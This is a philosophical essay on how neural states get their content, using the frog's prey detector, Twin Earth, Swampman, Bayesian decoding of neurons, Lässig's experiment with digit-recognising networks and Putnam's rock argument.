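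Dretske saw a difficulty with this and illustrated it with marine bacteria. Oxygen harms them, and they contain tiny magnets that steer them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. When that happens, the magnets have misrepresented where the sediment is if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but they are correct if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. They indicate the sediment only by indicating the field, so anything that recruited them to indicate one also recruited them to indicate the other. The same problem applies to the frog's fibres, which indicate food only by indicating something small, dark and moving.

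Dretske first replied that determinate content requires an animal that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. The list of intermediate signs would then never be complete, so no state could have the function of indicating all of them. Barry Loewer answered that the list is complete when the animal dies. The requirement also rules out content in innate senses, and Dretske later stopped treating it as a condition for having content at all.

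The strictness of indication is also a problem. If one drifting seed set off the fibres while evolution was recruiting them, the fibres did not indicate flies even then. Eliasmith adds that experimenters never measure a probability of exactly one between a stimulus and a neural response.

Fodor's own solution to the disjunction problem makes no reference to history. On his *asymmetric dependence* theory, a state means "dog" if dogs cause it and everything else that causes it does so only because dogs do. A fox in poor light makes someone think "dog" because she mistakes it for a dog. If dogs could no longer cause that thought, neither could foxes, but if she learned to tell the two apart, foxes would stop causing it and dogs would still do so. The dependence has to hold at a single time. Otherwise, when a dog has been trained to salivate at a bell, its salivation would mean food, since the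 bell causes salivation only because food did so earlier.

The theory has trouble assigning a content to the frog's fibre. If flies turned pale, they would stop setting off the fibre but dark pellets would still do so, so the effect of pellets does not depend on the effect of flies. Both depend on the fibre's response to small dark moving things, which makes those a better candidate. But those things affect the fibre only through an image on the retina. If they came to look different, the old image would still make the fibre fire, so the most basic cause appears to be the image. The effect of a current from an electrode depends on none of these. Since Fodor requires *every* other cause to depend on the basic one, the fibre would strictly mean nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports both difficulties as general objections to the theory, and adds that it is hard to say why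 the power of foxes to cause a thought should depend on the power of dogs to cause it without mentioning that the thought already means "dog".

### What evolution selected the signal for

Teleosemantic theories usually define a trait's function as the past effect that led natural selection to preserve it. Hearts have always pumped blood and made a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so only pumping is their function. Selection can therefore distinguish things that always occur together, provided that only one of them made a difference to survival. This is a reply to Fodor, who argued that selection could not distinguish flies from small dark moving things if the two always occurred together in the frog's habitat.

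In the frog, however, both made a difference. The philosopher Karen Neander illustrates the problem using the example of an antelope gene. The gene changes the shape of haemoglobin, which increases oxygen uptake. This lets the antelope reach richer pasture on higher ground, which improves its health and its chances of reproducing. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects. Similarly, the frog's detector responded to small dark moving things, which helped the frog catch them and get food. The history of selection includes the whole chain, so a theory needs a way to determine which link supplies the content.

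Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses the signal. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger, so the slap means danger, even if many slaps are false alarms. In the frog, the user is the system that catches prey. That system fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped, so the firing means there is frog food there.

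Critics question why, on Millikan's theory, the firing represents only food. Ancestral frogs could not have caught a fly without light and a retinal image, or survived without oxygen. Millikan can exclude oxygen, because she counts only conditions that vary with the signal, but the retinal image does vary with it. Catching a fly also did not help a frog if the fly was infected or a crow was nearby. The theory therefore seems to give the firing an implausible content, something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby".

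Neander looks instead at the system that produces the signal. Evolution selected the frog's visual system for firing in response to certain things, and it could select only responses that the system was able to make. An object's size, darkness and movement affect the retina but its nutritional value does not, so the firing means that something small, dark and moving is there. The system also responds to retinal images, but it does so as a means of responding to the object in front of the frog, and not the other way round. Neander uses this asymmetry to exclude the image from the signal's content, which gives her an answer to the problem that troubled Dretske.

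Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, on which Millikan's and Neander's theories disagree. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things cause. Those kimu enjoy being in the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at something red, and as a result they avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Natural selection spread the mutation only because it kept the kimu away from snorf. Millikan accepts that the state means "fewer snorf this way" on her theory. It means "red" on Neander's. Pietroski points out that the kimu would run into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag, and that they might not recognise a snorf if they saw one.

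For perception, "red" seems the better answer. But Millikan asks how a tortoise could think about food if content has to be something that affects the senses, since nobody can see that a plant is nutritious. Neander's theory is not meant to answer this. Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, notes that it covers only low-level cognition without concepts. Collier contrasts Neander's theory with a probabilistic version, on which a state represents what it has the function of *covarying* with. Food can covary with a nerve's firing even though its nutritional value cannot cause the firing, so this version does not exclude "food" for the reason Neander's does.

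In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea asks which relation between internal states and the world explains a system's success at a task. He counts an outcome as a task if the system brings it about reliably in varied circumstances, and if evolution, learning or the system's own survival has helped to stabilise it. The relation may be a correlation, or a correspondence of structure like the one between a map and a city. If the frog's task is to get food, the firing's correlation with food explains success directly. Its correlation with small dark moving things explains success only with the added fact that such things are usually food. This favours "food" as the content, although Shea does not expect every content to be perfectly determinate.

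### The view from the animal's side

Eliasmith thinks experimenters have been asking the wrong statistical question. They usually present a known stimulus *s* and record the response *r*, which gives them p(r|s), the probability of the response given the stimulus. An animal has the opposite problem. It has the response and needs p(s|r), the probability that a certain stimulus is there given the response. Bayes' rule connects the two:

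p(s|r) × p(r) = p(r|s) × p(s)

The term p(s), the frequency of the stimulus, makes a large difference. Suppose a fibre fires at 90 per cent of flies and 90 per cent of pellets. An experimenter who measures only p(r|s) will find no difference between the two. But if the frog lives where there are 99 flies for every pellet, and nothing else makes the fibre fire, a burst of firing means a 99 per cent chance of a fly.

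Eliasmith's main example is H1, a blowfly neuron sensitive to the speed at which things move across the fly's view. Robert de Ruyter van Steveninck and William Bialek tethered a fly and recorded from this neuron long enough to estimate how often each speed occurred together with each number of impulses. The average number of impulses for a given speed followed an S-shaped curve, while the best estimate of speed for a given number of impulses was nearly a straight line. Eliasmith takes this as a sign that representation looks simpler from the animal's side. The simpler description is useful, but it does not show that the rest of the fly's brain makes the same estimate.

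According to his theory of content, the *statistical dependence hypothesis*, the causes that matter for a neuron's content are those on which its responses depend most strongly across all stimulus conditions. The usual measure of this dependence is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. On a particular occasion, though, a response refers to whatever it depends on most strongly under the conditions at the time. If an experimenter flashes several lights in quick succession and H1 fires as though something had moved, the firing refers to the flashes but means that something is moving at a certain speed, so the fly has misrepresented the flashes.

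For the frog, the hypothesis favours "small dark moving thing" over "food", because the fibres fire at moving pellets and not at motionless food outside their receptive fields. But an object can affect the fibres only through the retina, so the firing should depend on the retinal image at least as strongly as on the object. The hypothesis needs a further condition to exclude the image. It also needs a rule for how often to count each stimulus, because the firing depends almost equally on food and on small dark moving things in a pond, but not in a laboratory full of pellets.

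| Theory | What determines the content | The frog's firing means | A moving pellet is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | what evolution or learning recruited the state to indicate | edible bug, on his own reading | a mistake |
| Fodor | the cause on which all the others depend | small dark moving thing, a retinal image, or nothing | no mistake |
| Millikan | what the users of the signal need | frog food | a mistake |
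| Neander | what evolution selected the producing system to respond to | small dark moving thing | no mistake |
| Shea | the relation that explains success at a task | food, most plausibly | a mistake |
| Eliasmith | the strongest statistical dependence | small dark moving thing, if the retinal image can be excluded | no mistake |

More research on frogs would probably not end this disagreement, since Millikan and Neander can agree about everything that happened to the frog's ancestors. Neander defends her choice partly by arguing that theories of vision need contents such as size and movement, because the visual system has to register what is visible before it can register what is not. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's reading of the kimu by arguing that content should make an animal's behaviour reasonable. Both appeal to what a theorist wants to explain, a kind of argument Egan would recognise.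 But evolution selected the fibres for responding to small dark moving things, and the frog's snap has to catch food to serve its function, whether or not anybody studies frogs. The dispute may be about which of these facts should be called "content".

### How exact the content has to be

Piccinini thinks philosophers have expected too much of the content of the frog's neural representations. On his account, basic neural representations are states of a running simulation of the animal's body and surroundings. They track things more or less accurately, whereas the content of a declarative sentence is simply true or false. They need only be specific enough to guide behaviour. He thinks neuroscientists should find out what a group of neurons responds to most strongly in good conditions. If "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" pick out the same things in the frog's natural habitat, it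 does not matter which label they use.

Piccinini offers a real solution to the problem of whether neural states track an object or its retinal image. When an animal moves its head or eyes, the image and the object change in different ways. A brain that predicts what will happen next and corrects its errors has to pick out what belongs to the object. This is a reason to say that its states track objects, and it doesn't depend on anybody's interests.

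He accepts that the content is indeterminate between "food" and "small dark moving thing", and denies that this does any harm. Dennett also considers indeterminacy in such cases unproblematic, and David Papineau thinks that content is indeterminate in animals that lack separate beliefs and desires. Accepting indeterminacy is reasonable for a frog, whose ancestors never had to tell the two apart.

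But this does not quite remove the question of error. The labels are equivalent only if nothing inedible in the pond is small, dark and moving, so a single drifting seed would make them differ. Piccinini says that an animal misrepresents something when it has another representation available that would make better predictions. A person who takes a horse for a cow in the dark expects it to moo, and her "horse" representation would have predicted better. By this standard, whether the frog is wrong about a seed depends on whether it has some other state that fits seeds better, which is a fact about the frog that an experiment could help to establish. If it has no such state, it has made no mistake that its own brain could correct, and calling the content "food" does not change this. Piccinini adds that language brings more exact contents, but says that a full account of how it does so has yet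 to be given.

### What the brain alone leaves out

Mercury in a glass tube rises with temperature, but air pressure also affects its height. The same tube can therefore serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge, and examining the glass and mercury won't show which it is. Most of the theories above imply that brains are similar, because they make content depend on ancestors, past learning or the surroundings, which an observer can't see by looking only at the brain.

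In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers contain XYZ instead of H₂O. XYZ looks and tastes like water but has a different chemistry. Before modern chemistry, a person on Earth and her double on Twin Earth could have been in the same internal states while thinking about what each called "water". Putnam concluded that her word referred to H₂O and her double's word to XYZ. Other philosophers extended the conclusion to thoughts. If they are right, an interpreter who examined only the two brains would have to interpret them in the same way, and would miss the difference in content.

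Piccinini rejects this conclusion for neural representations. He compares the case with jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. When people could not tell them apart, "jade" referred to both, rather than to one in one place and the other in another. Likewise, a neural state that responds equally to two substances represents whatever the animal uses it to track, regardless of any hidden chemical difference between them.

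How much a reader who knew only the brain would miss depends on which theory is right. Suppose a frog on another planet has a brain identical to an Earth frog's, but snapping helped its ancestors by ridding them of parasites, not by feeding them. The two frogs' firings mean different things on Millikan's theory but the same thing on Neander's, as long as evolution selected both visual systems for responding to small dark moving things. The reader could identify the features that trigger the firing if she could also work out how the eye responds to light, but she would not know whether evolution had selected that response.

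In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by accident and forming an exact physical duplicate of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks and talks as Davidson did, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on the theories of Dretske, Millikan and Neander his brain states have no content. Fodor's theory does not have this consequence, because it depends only on what would cause what at present.

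Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman thinks nothing. Dretske tried to weaken that reaction with an imaginary car. A storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a duplicate of his old Tercel, except that its "gas gauge" does not move with the amount of fuel in the tank. The gauge isn't broken, though it may seem so, because nobody designed it to do anything. Millikan and Neander respond instead that their theories describe what content really is, as chemistry describes what water really is. On this view, Swampman might look like a thinker without being one, just as XYZ would look like water without being water.

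Consciousness makes these replies harder to accept. Many philosophers think that a person's experience at a given moment depends only on the state of her body at that moment. If so, Swampman has a sensation of red when Davidson would have had one. It then presumably seems to him that he sees something red, and that is a state with content. Dretske avoids this conclusion by denying that experience depends only on the body's present state, which means accepting that Swampman experiences nothing.

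Even without the history, a reader can learn something from the organism alone. In *Beyond Belief* (1982), Dennett introduced the idea of a *notional world*, the environment, or class of environments, to which an organism is suited as it is now. Somebody who received a frog from an unknown planet could work out that it would do well where small edible things move within reach of its tongue. Davidson and Swampman share a notional world, and so do Putnam's doubles. But a notional world is a class of possible environments, and the one the doubles share includes both places with H₂O and places with XYZ. A reader also needs the whole organism to work out its notional world. If she had only the frog's brain, she could not examine its stomach to learn what it can digest.

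### Content from internal relations

Some philosophers think the brain alone determines what its states represent. They argue that a visual experience of a red square cannot also be an experience of a green triangle, whatever the person's surroundings or past. A string of bits is different, because one program can open it as a picture and another as music. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, suggests that the difference lies in a state's relations to the other states in the same system, which might leave only one thing for it to represent.

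Lässig measures ambiguity by the conditional entropy H(I|R), the uncertainty that remains about the interpretation I once the representation R is known. The entropy is zero if only one interpretation is possible and log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, if ten are equally likely.

To test the idea, Lässig used small artificial networks designed to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST image collection. Each network had 784 inputs, one for each pixel, two hidden layers of 50 units, and ten output units, one for each digit. Some networks were trained in the ordinary way, and others with *dropout*, which switches off a random 20 per cent of the hidden units at each step. A third group was not trained. Lässig then shuffled the output units and asked whether one could tell from the connections alone which digit each unit stood for.

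The method measures how alike each pair of output units is by taking the cosine of the angle between their lists of 50 incoming connection weights. The results form a ten-by-ten table. Lässig averaged the tables of five networks whose output units were in a known order. For each of ten further networks, a program tried all 3,628,800 possible orders of the units and chose the one that brought the network's table closest to the average.

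This method correctly identified every output unit in the networks trained with dropout, 38 per cent in those with ordinary training and 12 per cent in untrained networks. Guessing would identify 10 per cent. By Lässig's calculation, ordinary training guaranteed only about a 12 per cent reduction in ambiguity. Yet the two groups of trained networks were almost equally good at recognising digits. The method also worked well when the reference and test networks had hidden layers of different sizes. But it needed several units, and with only two it did no better than chance, because unit A is exactly as similar to unit B as B is to A.

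The experiment shows that networks trained on the same task can develop the same internal geometry, and that this geometry can be distinctive enough to match one network's units with another's. It does not show that the geometry supplies the content. The word "seven" comes from the five reference networks, whose labels Lässig already knew. The program also starts with the information that the answer is one of ten digits. Lässig acknowledges that the experiment therefore measures H(I|R,C), the ambiguity that remains given both R and the context C.

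Lässig replies that a reader might infer the context too. Another decoder could tell from the output weights whether a network had learned digits or pictures of clothing, with 99.8 per cent accuracy for networks trained with dropout. A universal decoder, trained on many kinds of network, might then need no context. But digits and clothing are easy to distinguish because their similarities form different patterns. If ten species of beetle resembled one another in exactly the pattern that the ten digits do, the decoder would label one of the beetles "seven", and nothing in the connections would show that it was wrong. This is the Twin Earth problem with beetles in place of XYZ. Richer systems would have fewer such duplicates, and Lässig found that accuracy relative to chance rose steadily as the number of units grew from two to ten. But even in a very rich system, a decoder could not distinguish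 H₂O from XYZ if every internal relation were the same.

The networks with ordinary training raise a further problem for the view that internal relations fix content. Their output units sort digits as well as those of the other networks, and training linked each unit to one digit in the same way. If relations among the output units fixed their content, most of these units would have no clear content, even though the networks classify digits well with them. It seems more plausible that the units have the same contents as those in the other networks and that the method is worse at finding them. A defender of the view could reply that the relevant relations extend through the whole network, not just its last layer, a possibility the experiment did not test.

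Lässig concludes only that if brain states alone determine experience, they must represent unambiguously. That may be right for what it is like to see red, but it does not follow that the frog's firing represents unambiguously, because its disputed contents concern things in the pond.

### Training in place of evolution

Artificial networks did not evolve by natural selection, but training gives them a similar history. During training, a procedure repeatedly adjusts the connections to improve the network's score. If a unit helps the network recognise sevens, the procedure preserves or strengthens its connections because it helps. This is close to what Dretske meant by recruitment. A standard objection to his theory is that nobody can say when an animal has finished learning and can start making mistakes. Artificial networks often avoid this objection, because engineers stop training at a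 definite moment and use the network unchanged afterwards.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend an external approach in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They discuss a bank that turns down a mortgage because a network has classed the applicant as a high risk, and ask what makes the network's output mean "high risk". Their answer draws on theories like Putnam's and Millikan's, in which content depends on a system's history and surroundings. They argue that these theories were developed for human beings and must be made more abstract before they can apply to machines. If they are right, someone who examines only the inside of the network will not find what gives its output meaning.

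Language models are a harder case because they learn mainly from text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how the vectors inside such a model could be about the world and not merely about other words. They require the vectors to have a causal connection with the world and a history that gives them the function of carrying information about it. Text can provide the causal connection because people wrote it about real things. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models meet both conditions, especially after further training on people's judgements of their answers, and that a model does not need a camera or a body to do so.

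Piccinini agrees that learning shapes a network's computations and representations together, so that they fit each other. But he thinks original content also requires a body that acts in the world and immediately senses what its actions have changed. On his view, unlike the frog, a network that only processes stored text or labelled pictures doesn't meet this requirement.

Even those who accept training as a kind of selection have to say what it selected for. A network that recognises digits learns from images that people have labelled. If they labelled a badly written digit as a seven, training pushed the network's "seven" unit to respond to it. The unit might therefore represent sevens, images that people call sevens, or certain arrangements of ink. Human feedback on a language model has the same ambiguity, because it rewards true answers and also answers that people merely believe. The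 designers' intentions favour one reading in each case, but a theory that relied on those intentions would make the content depend on the designers' minds.

On a historical theory, a network's finished weights do not determine the content of its representations, because training on different material could in principle produce the same weights. An accident could also produce them, and the resulting network would be an artificial counterpart of Swampman. But when an engineer copies a trained network onto a new machine, the copy has its weights because the original's training succeeded, so it has a claim to the same history and, on such a theory, to the same contents.

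## How a better reader narrows the set of possible causes

A reader can usually tell from a burst of impulses only that some causes are more likely than others, so we can treat her category of causes as p(s|r), the probability of each possible stimulus given the response. Bayes' rule lets her calculate this from p(r|s), which describes how the cell responds to each stimulus, and the *prior*, p(s), which is the probability she gave each stimulus before she observed the response. She can learn p(r|s) by experiment. Two readers of the same impulses can therefore disagree because they know different things about the cell or because they expected different stimuli.

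Fred Rieke, David Warland and colleagues set out this view of neurons in their book *Spikes* (1997). The Bactra Review's review of the book explains the view with a homunculus, an imagined little man who has only the impulses and wants to know what stimulus to expect. Eliasmith traces the approach to Fitzhugh's 1958 work, in which he inferred a stimulus from the response of a nerve fibre. Fitzhugh used his knowledge of the stimulus only afterwards, to check his answers.

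Nobody can measure the whole distribution for a real cell. In his lecture slides, Rieke considers a window of about 100 milliseconds, divided into one-millisecond steps. If each step either contains an impulse or does not, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible responses, more than 10³⁰. A typical experiment collects about 10,000 impulses, so researchers have to approximate. With an invented cell and a handful of stimuli, one can calculate everything exactly.

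### Eight stimuli and one cell

Suppose that an object can be small or large, dark or light, and moving or still. That makes eight kinds of stimulus, which we can assume are equally common. A cell fires when, and only when, the object is small, dark and moving. One reader knows only that the cell never fires for large objects. When it fires, she can rule out the four kinds with a large object, but she has no reason to prefer any of the other four. Readers who know more about the cell can rule out more.

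| What the reader knows about the cell | Possible causes when it fires | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 8 | 3 bits |
| it fires only for small things | 4 | 2 bits |
| it fires only for small, dark things | 2 | 1 bit |
| it fires only for small, dark, moving things | 1 | 0 bits |

Each halving of the list of possible causes removes one bit of uncertainty. The impulses are the same in every row. The readers differ only in what they know about p(r|s), and any of them could shorten the list by trying more stimuli. The reader in the second row is right that the cause is small. She still has two bits of uncertainty because she doesn't know that the cell responds to only one of her four candidates.

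Silence carries some information too. It rules out one stimulus and leaves seven, with an uncertainty of log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. Someone who fully understands the cell therefore learns 3 bits when it fires and about 0.19 bits when it doesn't. Since it fires for one stimulus in eight, the average is:

(1/8 × 3) + (7/8 × 0.19) ≈ 0.54 bits

This average is the mutual information between the stimulus and the response, and no analysis of the response can raise it. By the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, a report that depends on the stimulus only through the cell's response cannot carry more information about the stimulus than the response does. Such a report adds nothing about the stimulus for someone who already has the response, so the response and the report together carry exactly as much information as the response alone. The report by itself cannot carry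 more than the two together.

The limit applies to any reader who has only this cell's output, whether a novice, a computer or an ideal interpreter. It also applies to later neurons that get their input from this cell alone. A reader with additional evidence can get past it. Suppose a second cell fires at anything that moves. When the first cell is silent, the second separates the three remaining moving stimuli from the four still ones, and the two cells together carry about 1.41 bits. An experimenter can also look at the object. Eliasmith treats this as the basic difference between an animal and its observer, because the observer can add the evidence of her own senses to what the animal's receptors supply, which is all the animal has.

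Real neurons have limits of this kind. Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and Categories*, cites a figure of about three bits per impulse, and he applies the point to error. Someone who has just seen a black dog can say it was black and not white, but as she compares colour swatches that are more and more alike, she will eventually choose the wrong black. Eliasmith thinks it would be hasty to say she misrepresented the dog, because her representation was accurate at one degree of precision and inaccurate at a finer one. Likewise, a reader who wants to know which shade of dark set off the invented cell is asking for a distinction that the cell doesn't make.

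### Flies, pellets and the prior

Suppose now that the small, dark, moving things in a pond are of two kinds, flies and pellets, and that the cell fires at both every time. Flies make up 95 per cent of them, so the odds on a fly are 19 to 1. When the cell fires, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two response probabilities:

19 × p(r|fly) / p(r|pellet) = 19 × 1/1 = 19

The reader is 95 per cent confident that the cause is a fly, but her preference for flies over pellets comes entirely from what she already knew about the pond. From the cell's burst she can infer only that something small, dark and moving is there. A longer recording would not help, because a fly and a pellet are equally likely to set off each burst. Even a thousand bursts from the same object would leave the odds at 19 to 1. In a laboratory where half the objects are pellets, an identical burst would justify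 only 50 per cent confidence.

Experimenters can easily get the prior wrong. Eliasmith points out that presenting a single stimulus repeatedly in effect gives it a probability of one, and we learn little from that about a world where other stimuli occur. He recommends presenting stimuli in roughly their natural proportions, though he admits that these are hard to determine. An animal also needs some model of what is likely to be around it. Eliasmith suggests that animals have rough models of this kind from birth, and cites evidence that infants perceive the unity of objects at three months.

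The cell's firing can support "fly" over "pellet" only if the reader finds an experiment in which the cell responds differently to the two. Suppose that when objects move slowly, the cell fires at 90 per cent of flies but only 60 per cent of pellets. A burst at a slow object then multiplies the odds of a fly by 1.5 and raises her confidence from 95 to about 96.6 per cent. If the cell responds to flies and pellets alike under every condition, she has to appeal to facts about function, such as what evolution selected the cell to do. Millikan and Neander disagree about which of those facts determine content.

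A high probability of flies does not make "fly" the content. The distribution includes pellets at 5 per cent, but it does not mark them as errors. Equating the content with everything on the list brings back "fly or pellet". If the content were instead the most probable cause, it would change whenever someone added enough pellets to the pond to make them more likely than flies.

Eliasmith offers a way to exclude the unwanted causes. When a cat in poor light makes someone think "dog", the thought doesn't mean "dog or this cat", because across all conditions the cat has a stronger statistical connection with her "cat" representation. This is plausible for a person who has both concepts, but like Piccinini's test for error, it doesn't help with the invented cell unless the animal has another state that suits pellets better.

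### Narrowing, replacing and redescribing

People use "better interpretation" for three different changes. The table shows one of them, in which the reader *narrows* her estimate. Each new list of possible causes is part of the previous one, so her earlier estimate was true but incomplete.

A reader may instead *replace* her category with one that includes causes she had excluded. Bayes' rule cannot do this, because a stimulus with a prior probability of zero still has zero probability after any response. If she thought the frog's convexity detectors fired only for small things, she would have given zero probability to the large dark square that excited them when it moved corner first. She would need a category based on outline instead of size. Researchers studying a network trained on a board game made a comparable change when they relabelled the board's squares from "black" and "white"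 to "mine" and "yours".

Replacements can be hard to judge because a cell's name often includes a theory of its content. Eliasmith describes a dispute over whether certain cells in the visual cortex are "edge detectors" or "orientation filters", and both names assume something about what the cells are for. Bayes' rule also doesn't determine what belongs on the list of possible causes. A cell's response usually depends most strongly on the neurons that feed it, so Eliasmith counts only causes outside the nervous system, which still leaves the retinal image on the list.

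In the third kind of change, the reader *redescribes* the causes in concepts she previously lacked, though the stimuli on her list may stay the same. A musician can learn to recognise a note as middle C, and a physicist can learn to recognise it as a vibration of 262 cycles per second. If the musician replaces every note name with a frequency, her probabilities don't change and she gains no bits.

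A better reader can draw new inferences. In *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, Churchland (1988) imagines a pedestrian who hears a passing car hum at 262 cycles per second as it approaches and 220 as it recedes. A listener who can recognise these frequencies can work out that the hum's true frequency is about 241, and that motion has shifted it by about 9 per cent each way. The car is therefore travelling at about 9 per cent of the speed of sound, or 65 miles per hour. Someone who recognised the notes only as C and A would have heard the same sounds, but could not have made the calculation without the physics.

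### Readings that depend on a theory

Churchland argued in *Scientific Realism and the Plasticity of Mind* (1979) that the concepts a person applies to her sensations do not come from the sensations themselves. *Qualia and Meaning* (Carrillo Canán and Vásquez Recinos, 2006) retells his main thought experiment, about people whose eyes respond to infrared radiation and who cannot feel temperature. Hot things look whitish to them and cold things look dark. They speak English without colour words, and their children learn "hot" and "cold" by looking.

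If some people had our sensation of white when they felt heat and our sensation of black when they felt cold, it would be more reasonable to translate their word "hot" as "hot" than as "white". If sensations determined meaning, they would mean black places when they said that food keeps better in cold places. Nearly everything they said about temperature would be false, although they would cook, refrigerate food and avoid burns as well as we do. Brown adds in *How to Revive Empiricism* that their philosophers would have equally good grounds to insist that our "white" means hot, and that we absurdly believe snow to be hot.

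Churchland concluded that a term like "hot" gets its meaning from the beliefs that surround it, and that the sensation only prompts someone to use it. On this view, a sensation is like an instrument reading, which is uninformative until somebody uses a theory to calibrate the instrument. Churchland also imagined a community that believes heat is a fluid, *caloric*, which flows from bodies at high pressure to bodies at low pressure. When its members touch a simmering kettle, they judge at once that its caloric pressure is high. Their engineers would presumably mark a thermometer in units of caloric pressure where ours mark degrees, though the mercury would stand at the same height in both.

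Brown discusses the discovery of Pluto. Astronomers compared photographs of the sky, each with around 300,000 points of light, to find a point that had moved. A person who knew nothing about how the photographs were made could not have said whether they showed stars or came from an electron microscope. Brown concludes that what someone can learn from a photograph depends on both the physical process that produced it and the concepts she brings to it. What someone can learn from a recording from a nerve depends on the same two things.

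Fodor's *Observation Reconsidered* (1984) argues the opposite, that two creatures with the same perceptual psychology will generally observe the same things when they receive the same stimulation, whatever theories they hold. Fodor cites optical illusions that persist in people who know they are illusions. Churchland replies that assumptions built into everyone's visual system would still be assumptions, and could still be false. He adds that even if learning never altered our sensations, we could learn to respond to them with different concepts. That is enough for his argument, and the trained musician shows that it happens.

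Carrillo Canán and Vásquez Recinos make a different objection, that the sensation provides part of the meaning of "warm". One of us might say "come close to me because you are warm" out of a wish to feel warmth, while Churchland's infrared people could want another person's heat only for its effects, such as avoiding death from cold. This may well be right about "warm" as people use it. But it has little bearing on a scientist who labels a frog's nerve fibre, since she doesn't have the frog's sensations, if it has any, and has to rely on theory and measurement anyway.

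Churchland thinks some descriptions are better than others, because a person can observe a feature only if it exists and her senses respond reliably to it. Caloric does not exist, so the caloric community's judgements are mistaken, however useful they are. Because the senses must respond to the feature, new concepts do not get a reader past the data-processing limit. The physicist who knows about frequencies cannot use them to tell apart two sounds that have exactly the same effect on her ear.

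### What happens to the content

All three changes occur in the reader and leave the system she reads unchanged. The system itself changes in a case Churchland describes, in which people wore lenses that turned their view of the world upside down. They adjusted after a week or so of ordinary activity, and were briefly disoriented again when they took the lenses off. Such training alters how the brain responds to a stimulus, so p(r|s) changes. Even someone who thinks content is wholly independent of interpreters can accept that it may change in such a case. The harder cases are those in which only the reading changes.

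| Change in the reading | If readers discover content | If actual readers constitute it | If an ideal interpreter's verdict constitutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower estimate | the content stays the same and the reader knows more of it | the content changes | the content stays the same |
| Different category | the content stays the same, and incompatible readings cannot both be right | the content changes | the content stays the same |
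| New concepts | the content stays the same and the reader can say more about it | the content changes if the new terms differ in meaning | the content stays the same if the ideal interpreter's concepts do |

If actual readers constitute a cell's content, narrowing their reading changes that content. "Small thing" and "small, dark, moving thing" are different contents, because responding to a small pale rock would be an error only under the second. A reader who moved from the first to the second would therefore get no better at reading the cell, like the researcher who regrouped her monkey trials.

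An ideal interpreter's verdict stays the same when an actual reader narrows or replaces a category. Whether it also stays the same when scientists develop new concepts depends on which concepts she uses. A definition of the ideal interpreter has to specify these, because all the physical facts could in principle be stated in more than one vocabulary. If she uses the concepts of a finished science, a new theory brings actual readers closer to her verdict. If she uses an idealised version of the concepts scientists have at the time, the content of a representation changes when those concepts change.

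Eliasmith's theory faces this problem even though he wants to "discover, not stipulate" what a neural state refers to. Suppose researchers can decode both an object's position, *x*, and *x*² from a group of neurons. He argues that the neurons represent position because every other quantity decoded from them is a function of position. But *x*³ would pass this test too, because *x* and *x*² are also functions of *x*³. Eliasmith therefore chooses the quantity that belongs to a coherent and useful theory, and the sciences use position, not its cube. He defends this criterion by saying that descriptions of the brain should fit our descriptions of the world. But unless he means the theory that scientists would ultimately accept, a revolution in physics could change what the neurons represent without changing the neurons.

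Churchland's examples avoid the difficulty because the reader and the system are the same person. When a musician learns acoustics and begins to hear a note as 262 cycles per second, her judgement has new content on every view in the table, because she could not have had that thought before. It does not follow that the cells in her ear have new content too.

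## Proofs and counts of how many readings fit

An interpreter could inspect and alter every part of a system and still find that several readings fit it equally well. Some philosophers and computer scientists have tried to prove that this happens under a given standard for a good reading. Others have built networks small enough for them to list the readings that meet it.

### Rocks and automata

Bertrand Russell held that we know at most the structure of the physical world, which is the pattern of relations among things, but not what the things or relations are like. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected that this would be hardly any knowledge. Suppose we know only that three objects stand in some relation with the structure of a queue. Any three objects meet this condition, because we can put them in an order and treat the list of pairs in which one object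 comes before another as a relation. We have therefore learned only that there are at least three objects.

Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, agrees that on one interpretation of Russell, structural knowledge amounts to a claim about how many things there are. On another, we know the structure of the relations between objects but not which objects they are, and this knowledge is far from trivial. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, also rejects the charge of triviality. But if any list of pairs counts as a relation, Newman's point is hard to escape. A similar problem arises when people match physical states to the steps of a computation without limiting how they may group the states.

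In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every *finite automaton*, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) explains the argument using an automaton that alternates between states A and B, and a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. Putnam groups together all the states the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes and calls that group A. He calls the rest B. The rock has then gone through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton requires. With a different grouping, it would have gone through the states of some other automaton.

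By Putnam's argument, rocks would have minds if implementing the right automaton were enough to have one. Chalmers replies that Putnam's mapping covers only what happened in those seven minutes, while a real implementation must also hold for what would have happened under other conditions. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to neither group. An automaton can also have rules for states it doesn't reach in a particular run, such as "C leads to D", and nothing in Putnam's grouping corresponds to those rules.

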